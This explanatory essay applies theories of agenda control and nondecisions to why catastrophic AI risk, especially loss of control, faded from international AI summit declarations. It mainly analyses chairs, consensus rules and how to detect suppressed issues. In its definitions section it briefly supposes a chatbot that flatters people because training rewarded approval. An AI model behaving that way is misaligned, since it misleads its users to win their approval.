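# Agenda control and catastrophic AI risk in international forums

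## Power over what gets discussed

Agenda control is power over which issues a forum considers, in what form and in what order. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1960s, mostly by studying American towns, and it applies equally to the meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. It was the first joint text from a continuing series of AI summits. The draft declaration for the fourth summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, did not mention catastrophic harm.

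Governments did not vote to drop the subject between those two meetings. The host may have preferred other themes, or a powerful state may have signalled that it would not sign. Drafters may have guessed at objections that nobody had yet made. Or most of the governments may have cared more about getting access to the technology, in which case nobody suppressed anything. The theory of agenda control provides terms for distinguishing these cases.

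### The risks in question

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale. One route is misuse, where a person or group uses an AI system to do deliberate damage, for instance by designing a pathogen or disabling a country's electricity supply. The other is loss of control, where AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It could cause loss of control, but either could occur without the other. A chatbot that flatters people because its training rewarded approval is misaligned, but its developer can still retrain it or switch it off. People could also lose control of systems that do roughly what each user asks, if institutions came to depend on them too heavily to withdraw them. Most discussion of these dangers concerns frontier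 AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

These distinctions matter for agendas because a forum can continue to discuss AI risk while dropping one of the risks. For example, a declaration may discuss fraud, discrimination and faked videos at length without mentioning loss of control.

### The mobilization of bias

The starting point is *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), by the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. A political agenda has limited room, so groups fight not only over policies but also over which fights get public attention. The handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider* calls this "conflict of conflicts" his major contribution. It also describes a struggle between "privatization" and "socialization" of issues. The side that is winning a conflict wants to keep it private, while the losing side wants to draw in bystanders who may change the result.

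An organization's rules, values and habits favour some issues and groups over others before any discussion begins. Schattschneider called this the mobilization of bias. "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized ..." he wrote, in a passage that the political theorist Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), called famous and often quoted.

An apartment block can illustrate the rest of the theory. Its residents elect a board that meets for an hour each month. Each meeting starts with the accounts, then turns to repairs that the building manager has priced. One resident, an electrician, believes the old wiring could start a fire. Nobody has priced new wiring or complained about the old wiring, and no board member is responsible for fire safety. The board has nothing against her, but it is much more likely to discuss the broken lift than the wiring.

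### The second face of power

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two political scientists at Bryn Mawr College, built this observation into a theory of power. They were joining a dispute over who ran American cities, in which sociologists regularly found that a small elite did and political scientists found that many groups shared power. Robert Dahl, the best-known of the political scientists, held that one party has power over another to the extent that it can make the other do something it would not otherwise do. He studied New Haven, Connecticut, by tracing who prevailed in a set of important decisions.

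Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this method captures only one face of power, in which A openly takes part in a decision that harms B. In the other, A works to sustain the values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public view. This sometimes happens openly, as when members of Congress fight over whether to close a debate. When it is most successful, they argued, there is no decision on a specific issue for a researcher to find.

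Bachrach and Baratz took an example from Dahl's own material. Richard Lee, the mayor of New Haven, had a Citizens Action Commission of prominent residents to back his urban renewal programme. The commission never vetoed any of his proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. They answered that the record would look the same if the commission were so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it might dislike. Dahl had himself noted how skilfully Lee estimated what the commission would accept. The absence of a veto therefore does not show whether the commission was powerful or weak, and the same problem arises whenever a diplomatic draft passes without objection.

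The following year Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, distinguished power from authority, force and influence. Suppose a sentry tells an approaching man to halt and threatens to shoot. If the man stops because he fears being shot, the sentry has exercised power. If he stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the threat made no difference, and the sentry has exercised authority. If he charges the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force and has failed to get compliance. Influence is when someone changes course without being threatened and without finding the demand reasonable, for example out of respect for the other person's standing. A government that gives up a sentence about catastrophic risk might do so because it fears a threat, accepts the demand as reasonable, or respects the country that made it, and the deletion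 alone does not show which.

A nondecision is the outcome when a demand for action is stifled, diverted or reworded before a forum has to decide on it. It differs from a decision to do nothing, which a forum makes after considering the question. In the 1963 article, the mobilization of bias could produce a nondecision by itself, without anybody intending it. By the time of their book *Power and Poverty* (1970), a study of anti-poverty politics in Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz had redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger argued in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) that this definition was so broad that it seemed to cover every occasion on which the decision-maker wins. *Power and Poverty* is more useful on the stages at which demands fail. Some are "suffocated before they are even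 voiced", in a phrase Lukes quotes. Others stay hidden, or fail before they reach the body that could act. Those that get through may still fail when officials carry out the policy.

### How a demand dies before the vote

*Power and Poverty* describes four forms of non-decision, and the apartment block can illustrate each of them.

Force is the crudest way to control what gets discussed, and it leaves the person excluded no choice about whether to comply. For example, the chair has the caretaker keep the electrician out of the room, or mutes her microphone if the board meets online.

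Threats and inducements leave her free to raise the wiring issue but change the consequences of doing so. The treasurer might mention that her application to enlarge her balcony could take a very long time. Or the chair might offer her a seat on the garden committee, with a budget, in return for dropping the wiring issue. Bachrach and Baratz count both promised rewards and penalties as sanctions, so both examples fall into that category.

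More often, people appeal to existing norms and procedures. The secretary points out that new items need fourteen days' written notice. A long-standing member remarks that this building has always settled things without scaremongering. Somebody proposes a working group, to report next spring. Laetus in Praesens' *The Art of Non-Decision-Making* (1997), a polemical essay on international summits, lists the "study commission" among the classic techniques for avoiding decisions, because it gives the impression of action while nobody acts on the crisis. The essay offers little evidence about motive. A board that knows nothing about wiring does need an inspection before it can decide, so a study can just as easily be a first step towards action as a way to avoid it.

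The last form is to change the procedures. The board amends its by-laws so that an item needs ten signatures and a costed proposal to go on the agenda. This is the most indirect of the four forms, because the rule applies to everyone and does not mention wiring. It is probably also the most durable, because the rule will outlast the quarrel and keep out subjects that nobody on the board has thought of yet.

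*Nondecision-Making* (Jordan-Zachery, 2018), an encyclopedia entry on the theory, includes a further route that needs no act by the board. Political scientists call it the rule of anticipated reactions, in which the weaker party foresees a refusal or a punishment and never makes the demand. The electrician has seen what happened to a neighbour who complained about the lift, so she stays at home. Bachrach and Baratz found a real case in a study of a small rural town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances. They knew that the town's leaders held rural values, that few of them came from the professions, and that the town traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and they kept their grievances to themselves. The leaders had made no decision about those grievances and may not have known that they existed.

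### Lukes and the shaping of wants

Lukes accepted most of this but thought it did not go far enough. He called Dahl's view one-dimensional and Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional. Bachrach and Baratz still required a conflict, in which the system kept people with an open or hidden grievance quiet. An investigator who found no such people had to presume that everyone agreed. They wrote that perhaps only a philosopher could usefully analyse whether the agreement was genuine.

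Lukes found this unsatisfactory and added a third dimension of power. He argued that A can also exercise power over B "by influencing, shaping or determining his very wants", and that the most effective use of power is to stop a conflict from arising. He had in mind control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing more than brainwashing. He pointed out that Dahl's own book on New Haven describes leaders who shape voters' preferences as well as respond to them.

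In the apartment block, the third dimension might take the form of a newsletter in which the board has told residents for years that the building is sound and that fires come from careless tenants. Nobody raises the wiring, and a survey of residents would find nobody worried about it. If the board had instead relied on by-laws and hints about balconies, the same survey would have found residents who were worried but had kept quiet. In practice, the two dimensions differ in whether the excluded people know that they want something. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical paper on the loss of human control, makes a similar distinction. It treats agenda control as a reduction in what a person can guarantee for themselves, before any contest over a particular choice begins. Its model leaves out the shaping of wants, which would change the person's utility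 function, the ranking of outcomes by which they choose.

Lukes also wrote that while decisions are conscious choices by individuals, groups and institutions can maintain a bias that nobody chose, partly through inaction. Summit hosts could maintain such a bias by each copying the previous host's agenda template.

Lukes's view requires somebody to say what people's real interests are, even when those people disagree. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, had already complained that this lets an analyst diagnose "false class consciousness" in any class that disagrees with him. Lukes replied that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) moved some way towards Lukes, suspecting that their own idea of interests was too narrow to deal with a community in which nobody dissents.

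Lukes's answer works well enough for the wiring, because the residents do not want to burn and an inspector can test the cables. It works less well for catastrophic AI risk. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so it is hard to show that a government uninterested in the risk has mistaken its own interests. Critics on opposing sides can also use the argument. One can say that the promise of economic growth has led governments not to ask about loss of control, and another that AI companies have taught them to fear a remote disaster. Either claim needs evidence of how a government came to its views, and its silence on the subject is not enough.

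### From towns to states

All of this theory developed from studying bodies that can impose a decision, such as the city governments of New Haven and Baltimore. A resident who lost an argument there had to live with the result. States have no common government above them. A treaty binds only the states that join it, a summit declaration commits only those that endorse it, and a government that dislikes the direction of a meeting can walk out.

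Agenda control, the second face of power, still matters among states, although their ability to refuse an agreement ought to make it less important than in a town. In a town, people who like things as they are have reason to keep an issue away from a majority that might vote for change. A state that opposes limits on frontier AI can let the issue on to the agenda, argue against it and then decline to sign. Its fallback outcome, meaning what happens if no proposal is adopted, is that it carries on as before. But an open refusal shows who is isolated and gives journalists and domestic critics something to quote. A discussion can also create expectations, such as a follow-up meeting or a mandate for experts, that are harder to refuse the next time. A government avoids all of this by keeping the subject out of the draft.

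The possibility of a walkout makes anticipated reactions more important than they were in New Haven. A declaration on frontier AI without the United States or China would leave out the countries where most of the leading developers are based. Drafters know this and can remove a sentence before either government comments on it. An outsider who compares the drafts will then see no objection or pressure, just as Dahl saw no veto from the Citizens Action Commission. Many international bodies also have a consensus rule, under which they adopt a text only if no participating state formally objects. A delegation that expects an objection therefore has the same reason to keep quiet as the school administrators in Springdale.

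Physical force has little place in a conference room, so control of the agenda depends mainly on inducements, procedure and the threat to stay away. *Emergency Politics After Globalization* describes how the UN Security Council won acceptance for resolution 1540, a 2004 measure that obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. Several governments were sceptical at first. The committee in charge gave them incentives not to challenge the resolution, and the Council refrained from punishing states that deliberately failed to comply, so even those states could present themselves as meeting their obligations. Non-governmental organizations and academics who had disapproved also received incentives to support the Council's approach. The garden committee in the apartment block used inducements too, but to keep an issue from coming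 up, whereas here they protected a policy the Council had already adopted.

It is also less obvious who is excluded. Bachrach and Baratz wrote about poor and mostly Black residents whose demands threatened a comfortable establishment. Those who want governments to discuss loss of control include prominent scientists and the heads of some of the world's richest companies, but they have no vote in an intergovernmental forum unless a government takes up their case. The public-health review *Corporate power and the international trade regime preventing progressive policy action* distinguishes closed, open, invited and claimed spaces by how people get the chance to affect a policy. At AI summits, companies and researchers have mostly been in invited spaces, where the host controls the invitations. Agenda control also does not always serve a minority. In a passage Lukes reproduces, Bachrach and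 Baratz noted, with opponents of the Vietnam War in mind, that the mobilization of bias "can and frequently does benefit a clear majority". If most states want to talk about development, a forum's habits may favour them over the few that want to talk about catastrophe.

How much any of this matters depends on the forum, because membership and voting rules decide who is able to keep an issue out.

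| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (since 2023) | Governments the host invites, with companies, researchers and civil society groups | No fixed rule; each government chooses whether to endorse the text | Voluntary declarations and pledges |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | One vote each: a simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions; often consensus in practice | Resolutions, mostly recommendations; new UN bodies and processes |
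| UN Security Council | Five permanent and ten elected states | Nine votes and no veto from a permanent member; no veto on procedural questions | Resolutions, which can bind all UN members; statements |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | Consensus | Communiqués and voluntary codes |
| OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) | Mostly high-income countries | Mutual agreement; a member that abstains does not block the others | Non-binding recommendations, including AI principles; occasionally binding decisions |
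| Weapons talks in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | More than 120 states that have joined the convention | Consensus | Reports and recommendations; possible protocols that bind the states that accept them |

The Security Council veto, the strongest in the table, does not extend to the agenda. Adding an item is a procedural question, so nine members can have a subject discussed against the wishes of the United States, Russia or China, though any of the three can then block a resolution on it. In the Geneva weapons talks, a single state of any size can block the agenda itself by objecting.

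## How the right to propose and the right to block decide an outcome

In these forums, some governments can propose a text and some can block one. The standard model of how much power each right gives comes from American school budgets. In many districts, only the school board could propose a budget, and residents could only vote yes or no. If they voted no, the district got a fallback budget fixed by law, which was sometimes zero.

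Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that majority voting gives the median voter what she wants only if someone is able to make a rival proposal nearer the middle. The usual theory held that she would get it because any other proposal loses to one nearer the middle. Without that rival proposal, a resident who wants a medium-sized budget will vote for a large one if the alternative is no money for the schools.

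### A text scored from 0 to 10

The same reasoning applies to a declaration on AI. Suppose the strength of its passage on loss of control runs from 0, meaning no mention, to 10. If the forum adopts nothing, the fallback outcome is 0. Each state has an ideal point, v, and judges a text only by its distance from v. Silence is a distance of v away, and so is a text at 2v, so the state accepts anything between 0 and 2v. (When a text and the fallback are equally good, assume the state says yes.)

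| State | Ideal point | Texts it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| C | 6 | 0 to 10 |
| D | 7 | 0 to 10 |
| E | 9 | 0 to 10 |

A chair without a vote writes the text and allows no amendments. Under a consensus rule, a chair who wants 8 gets at most 4, because State A objects to anything higher. That limit would stay at 4 even if the other four states all wanted 10. If A's ideal point were 0, A could block anything above 0 alone and without giving a reason. Talks on plastics and on autonomous weapons have stalled under consensus rules in much this way.

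Majority voting removes A's veto. The chair who wants 8 now gets 8, with A voting against. But a chair who wants 1 can also get 1. All five states prefer 1 to nothing, so the text passes unanimously, even though all five would prefer 2. If the chair had to allow amendments, somebody would propose 6, the median. C, D and E prefer 6 to anything lower, and A, B and C prefer it to anything higher, so no other number can beat it. The ban on amendments therefore moves the outcome five points, from 6 to the 1 this chair wants. Romer and Rosenthal give the opposite example, in which an imaginary community of three voters decides on a new bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, the community approves a spending plan that all three think is too large.

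Their model also shows that the fallback matters as much as the proposal: "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat." Oregon offered a test, because the budget a school district could raise without a vote depended on its 1916 tax base. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a large base in 1916 should spend less today, because their voters lose less by rejecting a proposal.

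In the AI example, suppose an earlier declaration that scores 1 stays in force if the new talks fail. State A will now accept only texts between 1 and 3, so the ceiling under consensus drops from 4 to 3. If the earlier declaration scores 2, A already has what it wants and blocks any stronger text. A modest early success can therefore make the next step harder. It also makes backsliding harder, since under consensus the other four states can block any attempt to weaken the earlier text. A host that drafts each declaration from scratch removes this protection.

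### Keeping the question closed

Some chairs can decide whether a forum takes up a question but cannot control what happens afterwards. Political scientists call this gatekeeping. Suppose that if the forum took up loss of control, amendments and majority votes would produce a text at 6. A chair whose ideal point is below 3 is closer to the status quo at 0 than to 6, and so prefers to keep the question closed.

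A chair whose preferred position is 2 would rather have a text on loss of control at 1, 2 or 3 than silence. She still keeps the subject off the agenda because she cannot prevent the forum from going past 3. An outsider could not tell her apart from a chair who wanted no mention at all.

*The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1987) analyses the risk that committees of the US Congress take when they send a bill to the full chamber, where other members can rewrite it. A majority of the House of Representatives could also force a bill out of committee with a petition of 218 signatures, but such petitions were rare and hardly ever produced a law. Shepsle and Weingast attributed this to the committee's second chance to influence the bill. When the House and Senate passed different versions, a conference settled the final text, and members of the responsible committees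 filled almost every seat at the conferences of 1981 to 1983. There they could block measures they had failed to keep from reaching the floor. Other members knew this and voted down amendments they preferred, which looked like deference to the committee's expertise.

If the chair at 2 had the same kind of final veto, she could safely open the question. She would veto anything above 4, so the majority would settle for 4, or slightly less to secure her agreement. States B to E would get more than silence, and A and the chair would lose nothing. Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005) showed in *Gatekeeping* that a gatekeeping right is in this sense inferior to an ordinary veto held by the same actor. They also surveyed government institutions and found that written gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent. Any gatekeeping at an AI summit is also informal. The host can leave a subject out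 of the programme because no rule entitles anyone else to add it.

Under consensus, every participating state can veto the final text, but doing so openly harms it diplomatically. If that harm is as bad for a state as a two-point loss on the scale, a state at 0 will accept a text at 2 rather than object. If nobody raises the subject, it gets 0 without having to object. Control of the agenda is therefore most valuable to states that could block a text but would rather not be seen doing it. A silence procedure also relies on this reluctance to object, since a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. UN negotiators used one in 2025 for the text setting up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

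### Why states give chairs so much power

Governments accept strong chairs mainly because negotiations go badly without them. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, first points out that the agenda of a large meeting easily becomes overcrowded or unstable unless somebody puts it in order. States also hide what they would accept, so talks can fail even when a deal is available.

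State A has a good reason to hide its true ideal point. If A pretends that its ideal point is 1, a chair who believes this will propose no more than 2, which is what A actually wants. State E may also announce that it will never sign anything below 5. Talks can then collapse even though all five states would have accepted 4. Chairs avoid this by meeting each delegation in private, learning what it would accept, and writing a single text that replaces the competing drafts.

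Only the chair has then heard everyone's real limits. A chair who knows the ceiling is 4 can offer 4, or offer 1 and say it was the best anyone could get. The delegations can't easily check this. Tallberg argues that chairs use this private information both to make agreement possible and to choose, among the possible agreements, the one closest to their own preference.

Chairs also control procedure. They set the order and frequency of meetings, choose between full sessions and small groups, give delegates the floor and sum up what the meeting has agreed. *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee*, a United Nations guidance document, notes that a committee cannot act formally unless its chair or a vice-chair presides.

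Tallberg expects chairs to have less room to shape the outcome under unanimity than under majority voting, because fewer texts satisfy everyone. In the example, the chair can secure any text from 0 to 4 under consensus, and any text on the scale under majority voting. Consensus therefore stops a chair who wants 8 but not one who wants 1. On catastrophic risk, this means that consensus protects reluctant governments from an ambitious chair much better than it protects worried governments from an indifferent one.

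States can also protect themselves from a biased chair through how they choose one. They can elect somebody from a country with moderate or weak views on the subject, or they can rotate the chair, in which case each government tolerates some favouritism because its own turn will come. AI summits have so far moved from host to host without an election or a fixed order, so they have had neither safeguard in full.

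Some evidence suggests that chairs influence outcomes. Tallberg studied two EU negotiations, one chaired by Germany and the other by France, and found that the government in the chair helped to reach a deal and shaped who gained from it. *The ‘power of process’*, an article on UN climate talks, compares the failure at Copenhagen in 2009 with the agreement at Cancún a year later. It attributes much of the difference to how the host and the UN ran the talks, since power and interests had hardly changed in between. Clingendael's *The Chair in the UN Context* (2005) found that chairs of UN bodies could decide an outcome, but only when the powerful states supported them and their mandate left them enough room to act.

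The rival view is that chairs mostly try to be neutral because people expect it of them. Tallberg describes this as an alternative theory, in which a chair's influence comes from legitimacy and persuasion and disappears once delegates suspect bias. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) gives this view some support from climate negotiations, where delegates let only chairs they trusted go beyond procedure and mediate. Both views can be true, since a chair can choose a meeting's theme and still run the meeting fairly. But if neutrality is the stronger force, changing the host of an AI summit should make little difference to the text.

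### What a failed summit costs the host

A host that has invited dozens of governments and the world's press cannot easily end the meeting with nothing to sign. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that a host that sets the agenda has a strong incentive to make the summit a success. That incentive gives the host energy but weakens its bargaining position. Tallberg (2002) summarizes the relevant principle in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, which the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik applied to EU treaties: the more a party values an agreement over its best alternative, the less bargaining power it has.

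The example must treat a summit with no declaration as a different outcome from a declaration that leaves out loss of control. Suppose the host wants 8 but would rather publish nothing than a text below 3, because such a text would embarrass it in front of the scientists it invited. On the last night, State A makes its own take-it-or-leave-it demand. A would prefer 2, but the host would reject that, so A asks for 3.

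Now suppose that ending without a declaration would hurt the host as much as losing one point of strength in the text. The host's minimum falls to 2, and A gets exactly what it wants. If it would hurt as much as losing three points, the host will accept 0. A state that wants no mention of loss of control, and could not have reached an agreement with this host before, can now have the passage deleted and still get a declaration. None of these reluctant states has gained power, and the host's preferred text is still 8.

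Failure can also hurt the reluctant state. Velasco and colleagues observe that negotiators use the visibility of a summit to get commitments out of participants, so the outcome depends on which side minds more about ending without an agreement. It also depends on which state is refusing to sign. A host loses little by publishing without a small country, but it might well give up three points to avoid the absence of the United States or China. In that case those countries have something close to a veto, though no rule gives them one.

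### Where the model stops working

The model assumes that the chair knows everyone's ideal point and that there is only one vote. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, also considered uncertain turnout and repeated elections. Repetition matters for annual summits because states offered a text at 1 may reject it if they expect a friendlier host next year. If AI is advancing quickly, though, waiting a year has its own disadvantages.

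The model also assumes that states care what the text says. A government that thinks a voluntary declaration has no consequences might sign a text at 9 even though its ideal point is 2, and we could then infer little from the strong wording about what that government will do.

The assumption of a single scale is harder to repair. Suppose three states, with one vote each, must decide whether a declaration will cover loss of control, money to help poorer countries use AI, or both. The first is worried about risk and reluctant to pay, so it ranks a risk-only text first, then both, then money only. The second mainly wants money but is happy to discuss risk, so it ranks both first, then money only, then risk only. The third wants a short text, preferably about money, so it ranks money only first, then risk only, then both. Risk only beats both by two votes to one, both beats money only, and money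 only beats risk only. Because each text loses to one of the others, a chair who arranges the votes in pairs can get any of the three by holding it back until the last vote. Shepsle and Weingast note that once an issue has more than one dimension, some majority can almost always defeat any given proposal.

Framing can also change what the scale measures. A government at 0 on "loss of control" might be at 6 on "keeping AI systems reliable", even if the text under each heading is nearly the same. It might also start at 6 on a text about risk and drop to 0 after another delegation describes that text as a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves.

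## How to tell a suppressed issue from one that few wanted to discuss

A table of ideal points shows what each state wanted, and therefore when a chair has kept something out, but real declarations come without one. If a declaration does not mention loss of control, an observer who distrusts the host can say that the host kept the subject out, and one who trusts the host can say that nobody asked for it. Either explanation fits the omission, as it would fit the omission of almost any other subject.

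Nelson Polsby turned this into an objection to the whole theory. In a passage that Lukes quotes, he wrote that for every event there must be an infinity of alternatives that did not happen, so a researcher needs a rule for deciding which ones matter. Polsby accepted one rule: study outcomes that a good many people in the community wanted and did not get. He rejected any list that outsiders drew up without regard to what residents wanted.

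An issue's absence from a published text is weak evidence of suppression, because forums with little interest in the issue would usually omit it too. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the issue is missing from the texts of 95 of every 100 forums that suppress it and 90 of every 100 that have little interest in it. An observer who began undecided and then found the issue missing should raise their estimate of the probability of suppression only from 50 to about 51 per cent. Now suppose that a finished sentence on the issue disappears between drafts in 40 of every 100 suppressing forums and in 10 of every 100 uninterested ones. Finding such a deletion should raise the same observer's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent, because a lack of interest would be unlikely to produce it.

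### The critics and the reply

Wolfinger thought the theory of nondecisions had three weaknesses as a guide to research. It made unrealistic assumptions about political life, it required data that were hard or impossible to get, and the data researchers could get did not support sensible conclusions about who held power. His strongest evidence came from Bachrach and Baratz's own work in Baltimore, where they defined nondecisions so broadly that almost any appointment seems to qualify. They counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. They even counted a business association's support for racial integration, because it helped to sustain an ideological split between middle-class and militant Black residents.

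Lukes reports that Wolfinger also raised a logical difficulty. A theory of people's interests may predict that residents would demand something if left to themselves. If they do not demand it, either somebody's power stopped them or the theory was wrong about what they wanted, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

An observer also cannot tell from silence who is in charge, because fear of how others will react can restrain powerful people as well as weak ones. Wolfinger cited a study of Seattle in which most of the businessmen reputed to be most influential favoured a law restricting compulsory union membership but were afraid to say so in public, and the measure failed. In Springdale, the town where school administrators kept their grievances to themselves, the village board gave way to well-supported proposals because it feared a rival slate of candidates.

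Three years before Wolfinger, Merelman's *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* had called Bachrach and Baratz "neo-elitists" who were propping up a discredited belief in ruling elites. Merelman cited Karl Popper's requirement that evidence must be able to prove a theory wrong. A theory fails that requirement if conflict counts as evidence of elite control and agreement counts as a "false consensus" that the elite has arranged. Merelman also doubted that leaders would want to keep issues off the agenda for ever, because political activists and federal officials tend to see themselves as people who get things done. The same is probably true of summit hosts, who need something to announce. But a host can be very active on computing power or skills and still leave out one awkward subject.

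The criticism that matters most for international forums came from Debnam's *Nondecisions and Power* (1975). He argued that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to distinguish covert control, where somebody deliberately keeps an issue out, from a general mobilization of bias. In the apartment block, the treasurer used covert control against the electrician when he hinted that her balcony application might take a long time. The rule requiring fourteen days' notice is an example of bias, since it applies to everyone, including the treasurer when he has a late item. Debnam noted that bias can even work against the people who make the decisions, which the definition in *Power and Poverty* did not allow for. He also thought that the ordinary methods for studying decisions could find any covert control.

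In their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that nobody can see a nondecision, but argued that a researcher can see both the grievance and the rules and values that obstruct it, and can infer people's motives from a close study of the situation, much as a court infers intent. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, they accused Debnam of contradicting himself by holding both that decision research could observe nondecisions and that they were non-events which nobody could observe. Their main reply was that in a fairly stable political system people exercise power mainly by shaping norms, precedents and procedures, which studies of decisions take as given. That is a good reason to study the rules, but a researcher still has to find out whether anyone keeps a rule in place because of what it excludes.

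Bachrach and Baratz's presumption of agreement is a better answer to Merelman's complaint. If researchers looked for conflict and found none, they were to presume agreement, and that result would count against the theory. Lukes rejected the presumption, but it seems right for AI summits, because the people who want governments to discuss loss of control know what they want and have said so. A researcher who cannot find any of them near a particular forum should hesitate to allege suppression there.

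### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

In 1971, Wolfinger wrote that nobody had yet done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. That same year, the political scientist Matthew Crenson published *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, which asked why some American cities had taken up air pollution later and less effectively than others. Lukes, who describes the book in detail, considered it a real advance. Crenson first showed that neither pollution levels nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain the differences.

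He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana, Gary and East Chicago, which were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the city had a strong party organization. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organization when it passed its ordinance.

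Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation was enough to keep air pollution from becoming an issue in Gary for many years, because people there anticipated how the company would react. The issue eventually emerged largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act. He found that even then the company influenced the content of the ordinance while hardly ever intervening directly. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", and then do nothing either way. The campaigner thought that if there had been a fight, "then something might have been accomplished".

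Gary and East Chicago differed in both industry and party politics, so comparing them cannot settle the matter. Crenson therefore turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was also less likely to become one where industry stayed silent about it. Strong party organizations usually made the issue less likely to gain prominence as well. Clean air benefits everyone a little, so it gives a party few specific favours to hand out, while its costs fall on a few firms with good reason to resist. Where industry had a high reputation for power, however, a strong party made the issue more likely to gain prominence, because the party could use the issue to bargain for industry's influence. Crenson also found that cities preoccupied with business and industrial development tended to ignore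 dirty air. A summit about growth might neglect AI risk in the same way, even if no delegation spoke against discussing it.

Lukes held that anyone alleging this kind of power must give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have acted differently and identify a mechanism that stopped them. He thought Crenson had done both. The grounds were that people would rather not breathe poison and that East Chicago, a similar city without a dominant company, had acted differently. The mechanism was US Steel's reputation.

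Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, found a gap in the first of these. Lukes had assumed, in parentheses, that clean air would not cause job losses, and for Baldwin this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". A steelworker who expected the mill to shut might sensibly have put up with the smoke. Lukes later admitted that he had been wrong to treat people's interests as if they never conflicted. Baldwin's objection also weakens the evidence from the 51 cities, because leaders in a city that depends on its factories may well both credit industry with great power and worry more about jobs than smoke. Debnam complained instead that Crenson had reduced the cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". In his view, a failure to act is evidence about power in a community only if a researcher can show that it was intentional.

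US Steel may also simply have been lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) discusses the political scientist Keith Dowding's warning against the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. A group may fail because its members are scattered and each has little to gain from organizing. Others may get what they want without trying because of their position in society, which Dowding called systematic luck. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

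Dowding suggested distinguishing a powerful group from a lucky one by seeing what happens when somebody challenges its interests. A group that is only lucky will be unable to respond. By that standard US Steel had power, provided Crenson was right about its influence on the ordinance. Lukes and Haglund object that powerful actors also help to create the conditions in which others fail to organize, for example when American companies can dismiss union supporters and face only mild penalties. They are right that the explanation need not stop at the weak group's own difficulties, but each further step in the explanation needs its own evidence.

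### Five tests for an international forum

The dispute yields five tests for a claim that somebody has suppressed an issue. Each has a result that would count against the claim.

| Test | What would count against suppression |
|---|---|
| Someone raised the issue | Nobody asked for it in public or in private, and nobody recalls having wanted to |
| It appeared in an earlier draft or a comparable forum | No draft contained it, and forums with similar members and tasks also leave it out |
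| An identifiable actor or rule removed it | Its sponsors withdrew it freely, or the drafters shortened every section alike |
| That actor had a reason to remove it | The actor gained nothing from the removal, or had argued for keeping the issue in |
| Lack of interest or evidence explains the absence less well | Most participants ranked it low when they were free to speak, or too little was known to discuss |

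The school administrators in Springdale would have failed the test of raising the issue, because they kept quiet. A missing request therefore does not prove that few people wanted to discuss an issue. But people who hold back often leave some trace, such as an internal briefing, a letter to an ally or an interview given after they leave office. If an investigator looks for such traces and finds none, Bachrach and Baratz's presumption of agreement should apply.

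Comparing drafts of the same text is better than comparing forums, because the members, the host and the purpose of the meeting stay the same. Researchers can do this with the UN's 2025 text on its AI panel and dialogue. Two forums usually differ in several ways at once, as Gary and East Chicago did, so comparing them is most useful when the same governments sit in both. Lukes recommends looking at how people behave when the power over them relaxes, as it did for Czechs in 1968. If a government says nothing about loss of control at a summit its most important ally attends, but raises the subject at a meeting the ally has skipped, it was probably holding back at the summit.

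If a rule kept the issue out, the investigator should ask what else the rule excluded. A consensus rule that blocks a passage on loss of control may also have blocked passages on export controls and on money for poorer countries. That would be Debnam's general bias, and it would be unfair to accuse any government of covert control because of it. The accusation would be fairer if somebody had changed the rule, or enforced it for the first time, just as the issue came up.

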